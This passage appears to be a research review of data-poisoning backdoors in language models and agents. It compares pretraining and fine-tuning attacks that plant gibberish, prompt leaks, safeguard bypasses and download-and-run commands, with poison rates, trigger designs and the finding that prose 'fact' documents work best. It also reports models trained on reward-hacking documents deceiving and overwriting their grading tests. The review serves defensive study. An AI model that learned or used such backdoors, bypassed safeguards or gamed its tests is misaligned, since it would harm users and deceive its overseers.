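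Most experiments add the poison to the dataset by hand, so they don't test whether an attacker could get it there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier work for concentrating on established sources such as Wikipedia and ignoring how developers select and clean web data. They study public discussion areas on web pages as a place to plant poisoned text, and estimate how much of it would survive crawling and filtering.

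Scale is the hardest condition for outside researchers to meet, because few of them can afford to train a large model even once. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones survive to the end. This would test scale and persistence under real conditions. But a harmless payload wouldn't meet the same resistance from safety training as a safeguard bypass, so the results wouldn't fully show whether a bypass would survive.

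### Why one failed attack rules out little

A failed attack shows only that a particular method didn't work on a particular model, and the choice of method can greatly change the result. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing their poisoned documents, with the same payload, trigger and 0.1% poison rate. In the largest model, the best-of-32 success rate was 3.2% with documents that imitated conversations and 92.7% with documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. If the team had tried only imitation conversations, the attack would have looked like a near-failure. Zhang and colleagues used imitation conversations in their unsuccessful safeguard bypass, so we can't infer from its failure how a prose version would have done.

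Chance also affects whether an attack works. In *SilentCall*, four training runs that used the same data and differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Despite these differences, their training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, was almost identical. Many pretraining studies have the budget for only one to three runs of each kind, and an attack that works in half of all training runs has a one in eight chance of failing three runs in a row.

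Researchers can also miss a backdoor by testing for it too early. Hu and colleagues saw little of theirs straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning on clean data. Testing poisoned examples by themselves can miss the risk too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect alone but were enough for a backdoor once the researchers added clean lists.

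If several teams tried different designs on capable models, with enough poison and repeated runs, and post-training removed the backdoor every time, we would have good reason to think harmful payloads are much harder to plant than gibberish. Attackers also can't be sure a harmful payload will survive training. They can practise on small open models, but they don't know how the developer filters data or post-trains the model, and they find out whether the poison worked only after the developer releases the model.

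## Pretraining experiments on prompt leaks and refusals in chat models

In October 2024, a year before the 250-document result, Zhang and colleagues compared gibberish with more harmful payloads. They were the first to poison a model's pretraining data, make it a chatbot through clean post-training, and test which payloads still worked. Their models were small and trained on far less text than commercial ones. But no later study appears to have repeated the full comparison, so theirs is still the main evidence on whether poisoned pretraining data can make a chat model leak its prompt or stop refusing.

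### How the four attacks compared

Zhang and colleagues used the published code for OLMo, a family of fully open models, to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, and in the main experiments 0.1% of them were poison. They trained a separate set of models for each payload so the attacks couldn't interfere with one another.

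The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Chat models use special formatting to mark who is speaking, and this formatting differs between developers. An attacker wouldn't know which format the finished model would use, so the researchers wrote the poisoned documents in the formats of five existing models. None matched the format of their own model, so a backdoor could work in the finished chatbot only if it carried over to a new format.

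The researchers used only clean data in post-training. They fine-tuned each model on one set of helpful conversations and one set of safe answers, then ran preference training on the same two datasets. They did not use reinforcement learning.

| Payload | Measure after post-training | Result with 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% with the trigger, and no more than in clean models without it |
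| Context extraction | Share of the prompt repeated in the best of ten answers | In models above 1B, more than a handcrafted attack extracted from clean models |
| False beliefs and product preferences (no trigger) | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer was more probable than the alternative | Consistently higher than in clean models |
| Safeguard bypass | Share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier marked as unsafe | No measurable increase, but the trigger often made answers incoherent |

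Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the poisoned model differs measurably from a clean model after post-training. That is a low bar, since an attack can persist in this sense and still fail most of the time. They also seem to have pretrained only one model for each combination of model size and poisoning set-up, so we don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

The attack on beliefs covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. For each pair, the researchers put 40 questions into the poison and kept ten others for testing. All 100 pairs apparently shared one model's poison, or about a million tokens each. The poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer up to roughly 25 percentage points more often than clean models did. But the test only compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it didn't measure how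 often the chatbot would recommend the attacker's product in its own words.

The researchers tested lower poison rates only for the gibberish payload. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. Those last two rates correspond to 1 million and 100,000 tokens in this training set. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used fall between them, at 420,000 tokens. The two studies therefore agree reasonably well on how much poison a gibberish attack requires, although Souly and colleagues measured it before post-training and Zhang and colleagues after.

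### What the prompt leaks show

A prompt leak is useful to an attacker only if the model copies text that wasn't in the poison. In the poison, an assistant repeated any user message that contained the trigger. The experiment tested whether the model would also copy new text by taking the test messages from a different dataset.

The researchers scored each answer by its longest common subsequence with the prompt, meaning the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a prompt $p$ and ten answers $g_1, \dots, g_{10}$, the leakage is

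$$\max_{1 \le i \le 10} \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(p, g_i)}{|p|},$$

where LCS is the length of that subsequence and $|p|$ is the length of the prompt. A score of 1 means that at least one answer contained the entire prompt in order.

Imperfect copies can score well on this measure. Zhang and colleagues say that their 7B model, before post-training, reproduced a 50-token prompt exactly, but the copy they print leaves out a clause from the middle. A copy like that would usually be good enough for stealing a company's instructions to its chatbot, but it might be useless for stealing a password or an account number, because the missing tokens could be the ones the attacker needs.

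To judge whether the backdoor gave an attacker anything new, the researchers tried an existing attack on clean models, using handcrafted requests for the prompt that were known to work. The backdoor extracted more than this attack in models with more than 1 billion parameters, and its advantage grew when the attacker could sample several answers. The handcrafted attack did better in the 604M model.

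Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. That can't be the whole explanation, since better instruction-following should also help the handcrafted attack. The October 2024 version of their paper instead suggested that larger models have a stronger tendency to pick up malicious patterns during pretraining. Five model sizes with one run each are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

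In the test, the model copied the message that contained the trigger, but in a real theft the attacker would have typed that message and would already know what it said. The attacker would want text from elsewhere in the model's input, such as hidden instructions or customer records. A model that has learned to repeat what comes just before the trigger may well repeat these too, but the experiment didn't measure this.

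Post-training also did little to remove the backdoor, but neither dataset was designed to teach a model to keep its prompt secret. A company that trains its chatbot to protect confidential instructions might get a different result.

### How much poison 0.1% is

In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in the 250-document experiments. It would fill about 60,000 documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in those experiments. The imitation conversations were probably shorter, and so even more numerous.

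The study doesn't show that a few hundred documents can plant a prompt leak, because the researchers tested context extraction with only one amount of poison in one amount of training data and didn't look for the minimum that works. They chose the gibberish attack for the tests at lower rates because it was their most potent and pretraining runs are expensive. Context extraction might also work with a hundredth of the poison, as gibberish did, or it might fail with half.

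We also can't tell how the amount of poison needed would grow with the training set. If only the amount matters, 100 million tokens would be enough for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 0.001% of the data. If the proportion matters, the attacker would need 1 billion tokens for every trillion, or 10 billion in total. Finding out would require holding the amount of poison fixed while changing the amount of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish.

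### The replication on OLMo 2

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated two of the four attacks, the gibberish and context-extraction backdoors, on a newer model. This replication was one of ten unrelated experiments that they ran in a single pretraining run, mainly to save money. They trained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, on 210 billion tokens. Context-extraction examples made up 0.1% of the data and gibberish examples 0.01%, each with their own trigger.

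Both backdoors worked. With the right trigger, the model leaked a much larger share of its prompts or produced far more gibberish, but without a trigger it behaved much like the clean control model. This comparison is unusually well controlled because the control model started from the same random weights and was trained on the same text in the same order, apart from the passages that the experiments changed.

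The ten experiments together altered 1.8% of the training data, so they could have affected one another's results. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training a partly trained model with the data from one experiment at a time, then measured the results of all the others. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another. So one model can hold at least two backdoors with separate triggers, and two attackers working independently could both succeed.

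They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Even the smallest leaked its prompts in response to the trigger. This is compatible with the weak result for the 604M model in the original study, because the backdoor there had to beat a handcrafted attack after post-training, while here it only had to make the model leak more than it did without the trigger.

Bordt and Pawelczyk confirmed that the backdoors form during pretraining, but their replication doesn't show whether the backdoors persist through safety training, because they tested the models before any. They list the finding that 0.01% poison is enough for gibberish among the results they replicated, but in the original study that figure came from post-trained models. They generated the poison with the original study's code and kept the 0.1% rate in a larger training set. For context extraction,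 this meant about 210 million tokens of poison, twice the original amount, so the replication doesn't narrow down the minimum needed for a prompt leak.

### Why the safeguard bypass failed

To try to make the models bypass their safeguards, Zhang and colleagues used poisoned documents in which an assistant gave harmful answers to harmful requests that contained the trigger. They tested the finished models on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with the trigger added to each, and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than the clean ones.

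In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues explained this failure by saying that ordinary safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor. They withdrew that explanation in the version published at a conference in 2025, where they wrote that the models couldn't reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so the backdoor had never properly formed. This would also explain why the result differs from that of Sleeper Agents, a 2024 study in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning mostly survived safety training.

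The evidence for the new explanation is thin. Conversational attacks are hard to score in a model without post-training, so the researchers offer only sample outputs for that stage. In the sample for the safeguard bypass, the 7B model's output starts with a statement that it doesn't know a great way to help, followed by a suggestion anyway, and then turns into nonsense.

After post-training, the trigger still often made answers to harmful requests incoherent. In one printed example, the clean model refers the user to a professional, while the poisoned model starts to describe a deception and then stops making sense. The classifier counted only unsafe answers, so a refusal and a paragraph of harmless nonsense would get the same score. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker got no additional harmful help, but not that the models kept refusing. The trigger may have switched off some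 refusals in models that were then unable to give a useful answer.

The models could have been too weak in two ways, with different consequences. First, they may have lacked general ability. They received only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining, and the 7B model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. On a set of difficult science questions, most of which have four options, it scored 25%, about the same as guessing. If this was the problem, the failure offers no reassurance, because the same amount of poison might work on a more capable model.

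The other possibility is that the models had too little poisoned data to learn from. Zhang and colleagues suggest this too, writing that the models didn't learn to chat coherently from the small amount they saw. In that case, an attacker would need more than 100 million tokens, and perhaps far more with a larger training set. The researchers conclude that bypassing safeguards through pretraining data alone may be difficult in practice.

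General weakness probably doesn't fully explain the incoherence, because clean models with the same limited training answered the same requests more coherently. The trigger itself seems to have caused much of it, perhaps by making the model write in a way it had learned from the poison, without the fluency it gained later in post-training. That fits somewhat better with the explanation that there was too little poison, though a more capable model might have learned more from the same documents.

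If the October 2024 explanation was right after all, the outlook for developers is better, because fairly light safety training would have removed a backdoor planted with 100 million tokens. Commercial developers do much more safety training than that.

Two further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could post-train the poisoned models on helpful conversations only, with no safety data, and test whether they answer harmful requests coherently when the trigger is present. If they do, the models had learned the payload and safety training must have removed it. If they don't, researchers could repeat the pretraining with the same poison and much more clean text. Coherent harmful answers from the better-trained model would suggest that the original models failed because they lacked general ability.

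*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US government research programme on backdoors, states that the jailbreaking attacks "did not persist as strongly" as the others. This wording suggests a weak success, but the original study found no measurable increase in unsafe answers.

### The missing follow-up

As of December 2026, there appears to be no other published attempt to plant a safeguard bypass through pretraining data. None of the earlier pretraining studies that Hu and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 paper tried it. *Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, planted a backdoor during pretraining without including the target behaviour anywhere in the training data. But its payload is a secret sequence that helps a dataset's owner find out whether a model was trained on that dataset, and has nothing to do with refusals.

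*PermaFrost-Attack* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) is the closest candidate for a pretraining experiment by its title, but its experiments used fine-tuning. The paper describes an attacker who scatters small amounts of poison across many websites in the hope that it ends up in pretraining data. The researchers considered poisoning at pretraining scale infeasible to study directly, so they fine-tuned six existing models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of examples. In each pair, a harmful request got a refusal without the trigger and a harmful answer with it.

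Even as a fine-tuning result, it is weak, because on the reported figures the trigger did little to make the models more compliant. Kumar and colleagues report that the trigger turned a refusal into compliance on 12% to 24% of test prompts, depending on the model. But on 15% to 27% of prompts, the model complied without the trigger and refused with it. The net effect on compliance ranged from a drop of 6 percentage points to a rise of 6, with an average rise of about half a point across the six models.

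Cost explains part of the gap. Testing refusals requires a model that has been through both pretraining and post-training, plus a clean model for comparison. Training a small model isn't enormously expensive, since Bordt and Pawelczyk trained theirs in 15 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. But a model that small might again be unable to give coherent harmful answers, and another failure would be just as hard to interpret. A convincing test requires a model that can clearly answer harmful requests when nothing stops it, and pretraining one from scratch costs far more.

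## Pretraining experiments on agents that run commands

Command-running is easier to study in small models than a safeguard bypass, because a model too weak to write a coherent harmful answer may still be able to repeat a short command, and a program can check whether it did. Souly and colleagues left backdoors in agents to future work. A year later, in October 2026, Hu and colleagues were the first to show that poisoning pretraining data alone can make a finished agent issue an attacker's command. Their best attack succeeded in about half of single attempts when 0.1% of the data was poison. A weaker version, with roughly as many tokens of poison as the 250-document gibberish experiments used, succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a thousand.

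### How the researchers built and tested the agents

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the main experiments, they trained every model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. They inserted the poison at random positions in this text.

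All the later training data was clean. About half of the supervised fine-tuning examples taught the models to turn requests into terminal commands, and most of the rest covered general conversation, code and mathematics. The researchers added about 15,000 examples of safe answers to risky requests, ran preference training on similar safety conversations, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct commands. The resulting agents answered each request with a single command, whereas a commercial coding agent works through many steps and reads a lot of text.

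For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test prompts on topics that didn't appear in the poison and sampled 32 answers to each. They searched the answers for the payload, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They had another AI model judge a sample of these commands rather than running them. It judged that 98.5% of those from the ordinary-string trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare-string trigger would work.

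The table gives the results at 0.1% poison after all the training stages. Each cell shows the best-of-32 success rate followed by the single-attempt rate, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model | Poison states the behaviour as fact | Poison demonstrates the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9% / 10.9% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
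| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7% / 50.9% | 3.2% / 0.1% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the 4B model with the ordinary-string trigger, the best-of-32 rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The single-attempt rate stayed between 48% and 51%. With the rare-string trigger, reinforcement learning lowered the best-of-32 rate from 13.8% to 10.5% and the single-attempt rate from 2.3% to 1.8%. None of this training dealt with the trigger or taught the agent to be wary of unknown scripts, so there was no particular reason to expect it to weaken the backdoor.

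### Documents that state the behaviour as fact

The demonstrations were imitation conversations like those of Zhang and colleagues, but in 32 chat formats instead of five. The other documents were ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change. They mentioned that the command should be run when the trigger appears, but didn't show an assistant doing anything.

The prose documents worked far better than the demonstrations, even though the demonstrations look more like what the agent will encounter in use. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a statement teaches something closer to a fact about the world. The model can draw on that fact when it chooses a command, and nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

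They didn't test this explanation directly, for instance by asking the models about the planted fact. Other research makes it plausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on synthetic documents asserting a falsehood often, but not always, came to genuinely believe it.

However, stated facts don't always survive post-training. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* studied this with a broader behaviour, reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers trained models on about 150 million tokens of text that described Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. In the largest model of one series, the share of answers that showed reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%.

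In a smaller Claude model, the same documents led to deceptive behaviour and occasional attempts to overwrite the tests that graded its code. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in these behaviours, although some milder effects remained. One possible reason for the difference is that post-training for a general assistant affects honesty in many situations, while the clean data in the agent experiments did not address the one false technical detail. If so, training that isn't aimed at the poisoning would be less likely to remove a narrow planted fact than a broad bad habit.

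The comparison between prose and demonstrations is flawed because the researchers matched the two kinds of poison by total tokens, not by number of documents. They combined 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles for the prose and 20 for the demonstrations, which allows up to 500,000 different prose documents but only 200,000 demonstrations. If the number or variety of documents matters more than their total length, the prose had an advantage. This could explain some of the gap between 50.9% and 0.1% in single attempts, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

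### Why the ordinary-string trigger did better

The rare-string trigger was a sequence of unusual characters that doesn't occur in normal text. In the tests, it appeared in a chat message, log excerpt or other short context attached to an unrelated task. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. In the tests, the user's own request contained such a path.

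The models learned the general pattern of these paths rather than memorizing a list. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4B model had a best-of-32 rate of 92.0% and a single-attempt rate of 48.7% on paths it had never seen, compared with 92.2% and 47.8% on paths from the poison.

The researchers tested the two triggers on different kinds of requests, though, so the gap between the results may have less to do with the triggers than it appears. For the rare string, they used tasks such as listing files or checking disk space, and rejected any request to download or install something because it might set off the payload by itself. For the ordinary string, they used requests to set up a machine or a service. The example they print asks the agent to use a remote setup script. A backdoored model then only has to put the attacker's address in a command that already suits the request, whereas with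 the rare string it has to abandon the task and do something unrelated.

The researchers tested the models on 300 ordinary command-line requests without a trigger, and after post-training no poisoned model produced the payload. They also repeated the rare-string tests with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger, or with no surrounding material. The payload then appeared in at most 0.06% of single answers, and in at least one of 32 answers for at most 1.0% of prompts. But they report no matching test for the ordinary-string trigger, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. We therefore don't know whether those models had learned to react to one company's paths or to setup requests in general. Reacting to setup requests in general would put more people at risk, but it would also make the backdoor much easier to notice.

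Models trained without poisoned data never produced the payload, even when the trigger was present. This confirms that the scoring works but shows little else, because the payload includes the attacker's address, which a clean model could not have learned.

Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. At the end of post-training, the 4B models with the prose poison matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of command-line requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. These scores are low partly because exact matching rejects other commands that do the same job, and partly because the models were not strong agents.

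### Larger models were more vulnerable

With the ordinary-string trigger, the single-attempt rate rose from 0.7% in the 0.6B model to 10.9% in the 1.7B model and 50.9% in the 4B model. All three trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the difference comes from model size. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training.

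The trend is clearest between the two larger sizes. The three 4B runs had best-of-32 rates of 87.9% to 96.7% and single-attempt rates of 37.2% to 61.8%. The 1.7B runs had best-of-32 rates of 24.4% to 83.5% and single-attempt rates of 1.5% to 25.7%, so the lowest 4B rate was above the highest 1.7B rate on both measures. With the rare-string trigger, the ranges overlap. Best-of-32 rates were 3.8% to 20.0% for the 4B runs and 0.3% to 9.4% for the 1.7B runs, and single-attempt rates were 0.2% to 4.0% and 0.0% to 1.1%. Three runs at each size are too few to be sure of a trend with this trigger.

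Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success showed no sign of levelling off. That is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters, and another experiment on agents gave mixed results. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a command backdoor into existing coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor worked every time at first. Clean supervised fine-tuning then cut its single-attempt success rate to 8%, 20% and 7%, and reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%.

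Those tests placed the trigger at a random point in the agent's work, and the 7B model kept the most of its backdoor. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point, the largest model kept the most, with final rates of 0%, 2% and 12% from smallest to largest. Comparing sizes is also imperfect because the 30B model has a different design that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. A backdoor from fine-tuning may also fade differently from one that formed during pretraining. In both studies, though, reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks removed little of the backdoor that remained after supervised fine-tuning.

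There is some evidence that larger models can acquire backdoors during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a set of English and French language models and planted two harmless triggers in their pretraining data, each with 25,600 poisoned samples. One switched the output from English to French and the other from English to German. In the 24-billion-parameter model, which is six times the size of the largest test agent, both triggers worked about 99% of the time. But switching language is a much simpler payload than issuing a command in the middle of an unrelated task.

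### What happened with less poison

The prose documents were about 200 tokens each, so 0.1% of the training data was roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also trained models on much less poison, always with the prose design. In these runs, they matched the amount of training data to each model's size. They had the resources for only one run of each kind, and they didn't test every combination.

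The table shows the final best-of-32 rate followed by the single-attempt rate.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6B (15 billion tokens) | 1.7B (40 billion tokens) | 4B (100 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% / 0.00% | 0.0% / 0.00% | no run |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% / under 0.01% | no run | 1.4% / 0.07% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% / 0.02% | 20.8% / 2.24% | 0.8% / 0.04% |
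| Ordinary string | 250 | 0.0% / 0.00% | 0.0% / 0.00% | 0.0% / 0.00% |
| Ordinary string | 2,500 | 0.0% / 0.00% | 0.0% / 0.00% | no run |

The result for the 4B model with 2,500 poisoned documents is the most relevant to small-scale poisoning. The poison made up one in 200,000 training tokens (0.0005%), and the backdoor was still detectable after all of post-training. When the model had 32 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts with the trigger, the command appeared at least once on 14 prompts, and in about 22 of the 32,000 answers. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the model had clearly learned some connection between the two. In a second test on the same model, with the trigger at a random place in the request, the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 1.7% of prompts.

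The strength of that connection in another training run is much less certain. The model with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. In the 2,500-document run, the best-of-32 rate was 0.3% after preference training, then rose to 1.4% during reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to the backdoor. With so few successes, a handful of prompts can change the result a lot.

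For comparison, the researchers used the most successful of three 4B runs with the full 0.1% of poison. In that run, the rare-string trigger had a best-of-32 rate of 20.0% and a single-attempt rate of 4.0%, about twice the three-run averages of 10.5% and 1.8%. Cutting the poison to a tenth reduced single-attempt success by far more than tenfold, about a hundredfold relative to that run and about 45-fold relative to the average.

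An attack that succeeds 0.07% of the time would be useless against one chosen victim but might help an attacker who can reach many. If agents read a page containing the trigger 100,000 times, they would produce about 70 commands at that rate. The actual number would depend heavily on what the agents were doing, because the successes came from only a few of the test prompts.

### Whether a constant number of documents is enough

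These runs don't show the pattern found for gibberish, where the same number of documents worked in models of different sizes even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 documents gave single-attempt rates of 0.02%, 2.24% and 0.04% in the three models. If a constant number were enough, we would expect similar rates, or perhaps a steady rise with size.

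They don't disprove the count rule for this payload either, because chance alone could have produced much of the variation. The 1.7B result is especially odd. Trained with 50,000 documents among 40 billion tokens, that model had a best-of-32 rate of 20.8% and a single-attempt rate of 2.24%. In the main experiments, with ten times as many documents among 100 billion tokens, the best of three runs at this size reached only 9.4% and 1.1%. Chance may have raised the smaller run's rates, or the extra clean text in the main experiments may have diluted the poison. Repeating the 50,000-document runs several times, with different amounts of clean text for the same model, would help distinguish these explanations.

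In the 50,000-document runs, success was much lower for the 4B model than for the 1.7B model. This also contradicts the paper's summary statement that success rises with model size in every configuration, though the statement holds for the final results at 0.1% poison.

Poisoning with 250 documents failed in all five runs that tried it, regardless of the trigger or model size. Even 50,000 documents produced a strong result in only one of three models.

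### Comparing the same amount of poison with gibberish

The 2,500 documents in the low-poison run contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. Yet the gibberish attack worked at every model size, while the command attack almost never worked. This suggests that it is much harder to poison a model into running a command than into producing gibberish, but the two experiments differ in several ways that affect the comparison.

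Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, and the post-training they tried removed their pretraining backdoors. Hu and colleagues tested for the command after three further stages of training. The two studies' scores also can't be compared directly, because the first measured a rise in perplexity and the second measured a success rate.

The documents in the gibberish experiments were also about eight times as long as the prose documents about commands, and most of their text was the payload. Each prose document contained only a short stretch of payload, but there were ten times as many of them, so the model saw the trigger more often. It isn't obvious which attack these differences favour. The failures with 250 documents came from a harsher test than the document count suggests, since 250 of the short documents hold only about 50,000 tokens.

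The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues is a closer comparison, because they also trained on 100 billion tokens and tested after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Their backdoor survived that later training with about 1 million tokens of poison and was almost fully effective with 10 million. With 10 million tokens of poison, the rare-string trigger made the 4B agent issue the command in 0.04% of single attempts. When each prompt was tried 32 times, the agent issued the command at least once on 0.8% of prompts.

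Zhang and colleagues also got their result with imitation conversations, the kind of poison that did worse in the agent experiments. Their models had a different design and no reinforcement learning, but neither difference seems large enough to explain such a gap. In the agent experiments, the command mostly failed to appear even before reinforcement learning began. So for a rare-string trigger, we have fairly good evidence that training a model to produce a command takes far more poison than training it to produce gibberish.

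The evidence is much thinner for the ordinary-string trigger, which is the more dangerous of the two. In the 4B model, it had a single-attempt rate of 50.9% and a best-of-32 rate of 92.7% with roughly 500,000 documents, and it failed completely with 250. Hu and colleagues report no 4B run in between, so the backdoor might need hundreds of thousands of documents or work well with 10,000. The trigger failed in the smaller models with 2,500 documents, but it was also much weaker in them at 0.1%, so they are a poor guide. A few more 4B runs would narrow the range considerably. Pretraining one took four and a half days on 16 high-end graphics processors, which is expensive for a university group but trivial for a large AI company.

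### From test agents to commercial ones

The payload was a fixed string, so the result is weak evidence about payloads that need judgement, such as one that finds valuable files on a particular computer. Separate research looks at planting data theft in an agent through fine-tuning, and nobody has yet shown that poisoning the pretraining data alone can do it. A fixed payload also makes the attack easier to block, because a defender who finds one poisoned document learns the server's address.

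Commercial training differs from these experiments in ways that could make poisoning easier or harder. Hu and colleagues left out mid-training, in which many developers train the model on selected high-quality text after the main part of pretraining. Mid-training without poison might weaken the backdoor, but a poisoned document that passed the selection might have more influence there than in ordinary pretraining. Commercial agents also go through far more post-training, some of which may make them less likely to run unknown scripts.

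Safeguards outside the model can also stop the attack after the backdoor has worked. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence because nobody can guarantee clean data. They recommend running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, checking commands before they run, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. A simple check can detect a command that downloads a script from an unfamiliar address and runs it immediately. But the check has to distinguish the attacker's script from legitimate ones. A user might also approve the command, because the ordinary-string trigger exploits setup requests, where users would expect such commands.

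## Fine-tuning experiments on bypassing safeguards

Several published experiments have planted a working safeguard bypass through fine-tuning data, some with only a few dozen poisoned examples. No published experiment appears to have done so through pretraining data.

Poisoning fine-tuning data has several advantages for an attacker over poisoning web pages. The datasets are small, so there are few clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples can use the finished model's conversation format, which Zhang and colleagues assumed a web attacker wouldn't know. The model is already capable, so it can write a coherent harmful answer as soon as it stops refusing. Little training may follow fine-tuning, so the backdoor is less likely to be overwritten.

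Most of these experiments also differ from web poisoning in the order of training. The model has already learned to refuse, and the poisoned data trains it to make exceptions. Poisoned web pages enter training before the model learns to refuse, so their effect has to survive safety training. Success in fine-tuning therefore shows how easily a capable model can learn a bypass, but it is much weaker evidence that planted web pages could produce one.

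### A few dozen examples in Llama

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta that already refused most harmful requests. Each poisoned example contained a harmful question, the trigger and a harmful answer. For each one, the researchers added a harmful question without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Ordinary instructions and answers filled the rest of the dataset, which held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The researchers then asked the model new harmful questions and had GPT-4o judge whether it complied.

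As in their gibberish experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They fitted this formula for the attack success rate to the Llama results:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an attacker who wants a success rate of 80% needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

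The formula is only a rough guide. It can't give a success rate above 86%, yet one Llama model complied with 96% of triggered requests after training on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. The corresponding formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 to 37 examples for 80% success, but the experiments took 50 to 90. It seems safe to say only that the Llama bypass took a few dozen examples.

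Souly and colleagues also planted the bypass in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack took more poisoned examples than it did on Llama, and they couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method. One possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. In the German experiment, with the same model, payload and amount of data, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

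The matching refusals may have helped the attack, since *Homeopathic Learning* found that contrasting clean examples can strengthen a backdoor. The experiments didn't vary the number of refusals separately from the amount of poison, and a company's fine-tuning data might contain thousands of refusals or none.

### Behaviour without the trigger

The Llama model that complied with 96% of triggered requests refused every harmful request without the trigger, so a developer who tested its safety in the usual way would have found nothing wrong. When a request contained a phrase that resembled the trigger, the model complied 7% of the time.

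The poisoned model's general abilities suffered, but the poison doesn't seem to be the cause. On easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison only 50%. Part of the drop came from models explaining their answers when the test expected a single letter. The poisoned model also refused 39% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 29% for the unpoisoned fine-tuned model and 6% for the original. These figures come from one poisoned model and 100 questions per test, but they suggest that a developer comparing the two fine-tuned models might have thought the poisoned one more capable and a little more cautious.

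### Where the poison sits in training

In the experiments described so far, the researchers shuffled the poison among the clean data. They also tried putting it all at the start or the end of Llama's fine-tuning. Poison at the end was very effective with 100 or more examples, but 20 weren't enough. The paper is inconsistent about poison at the start. According to the text, 20 examples were enough, but a chart caption describes this placement as mostly ineffective.

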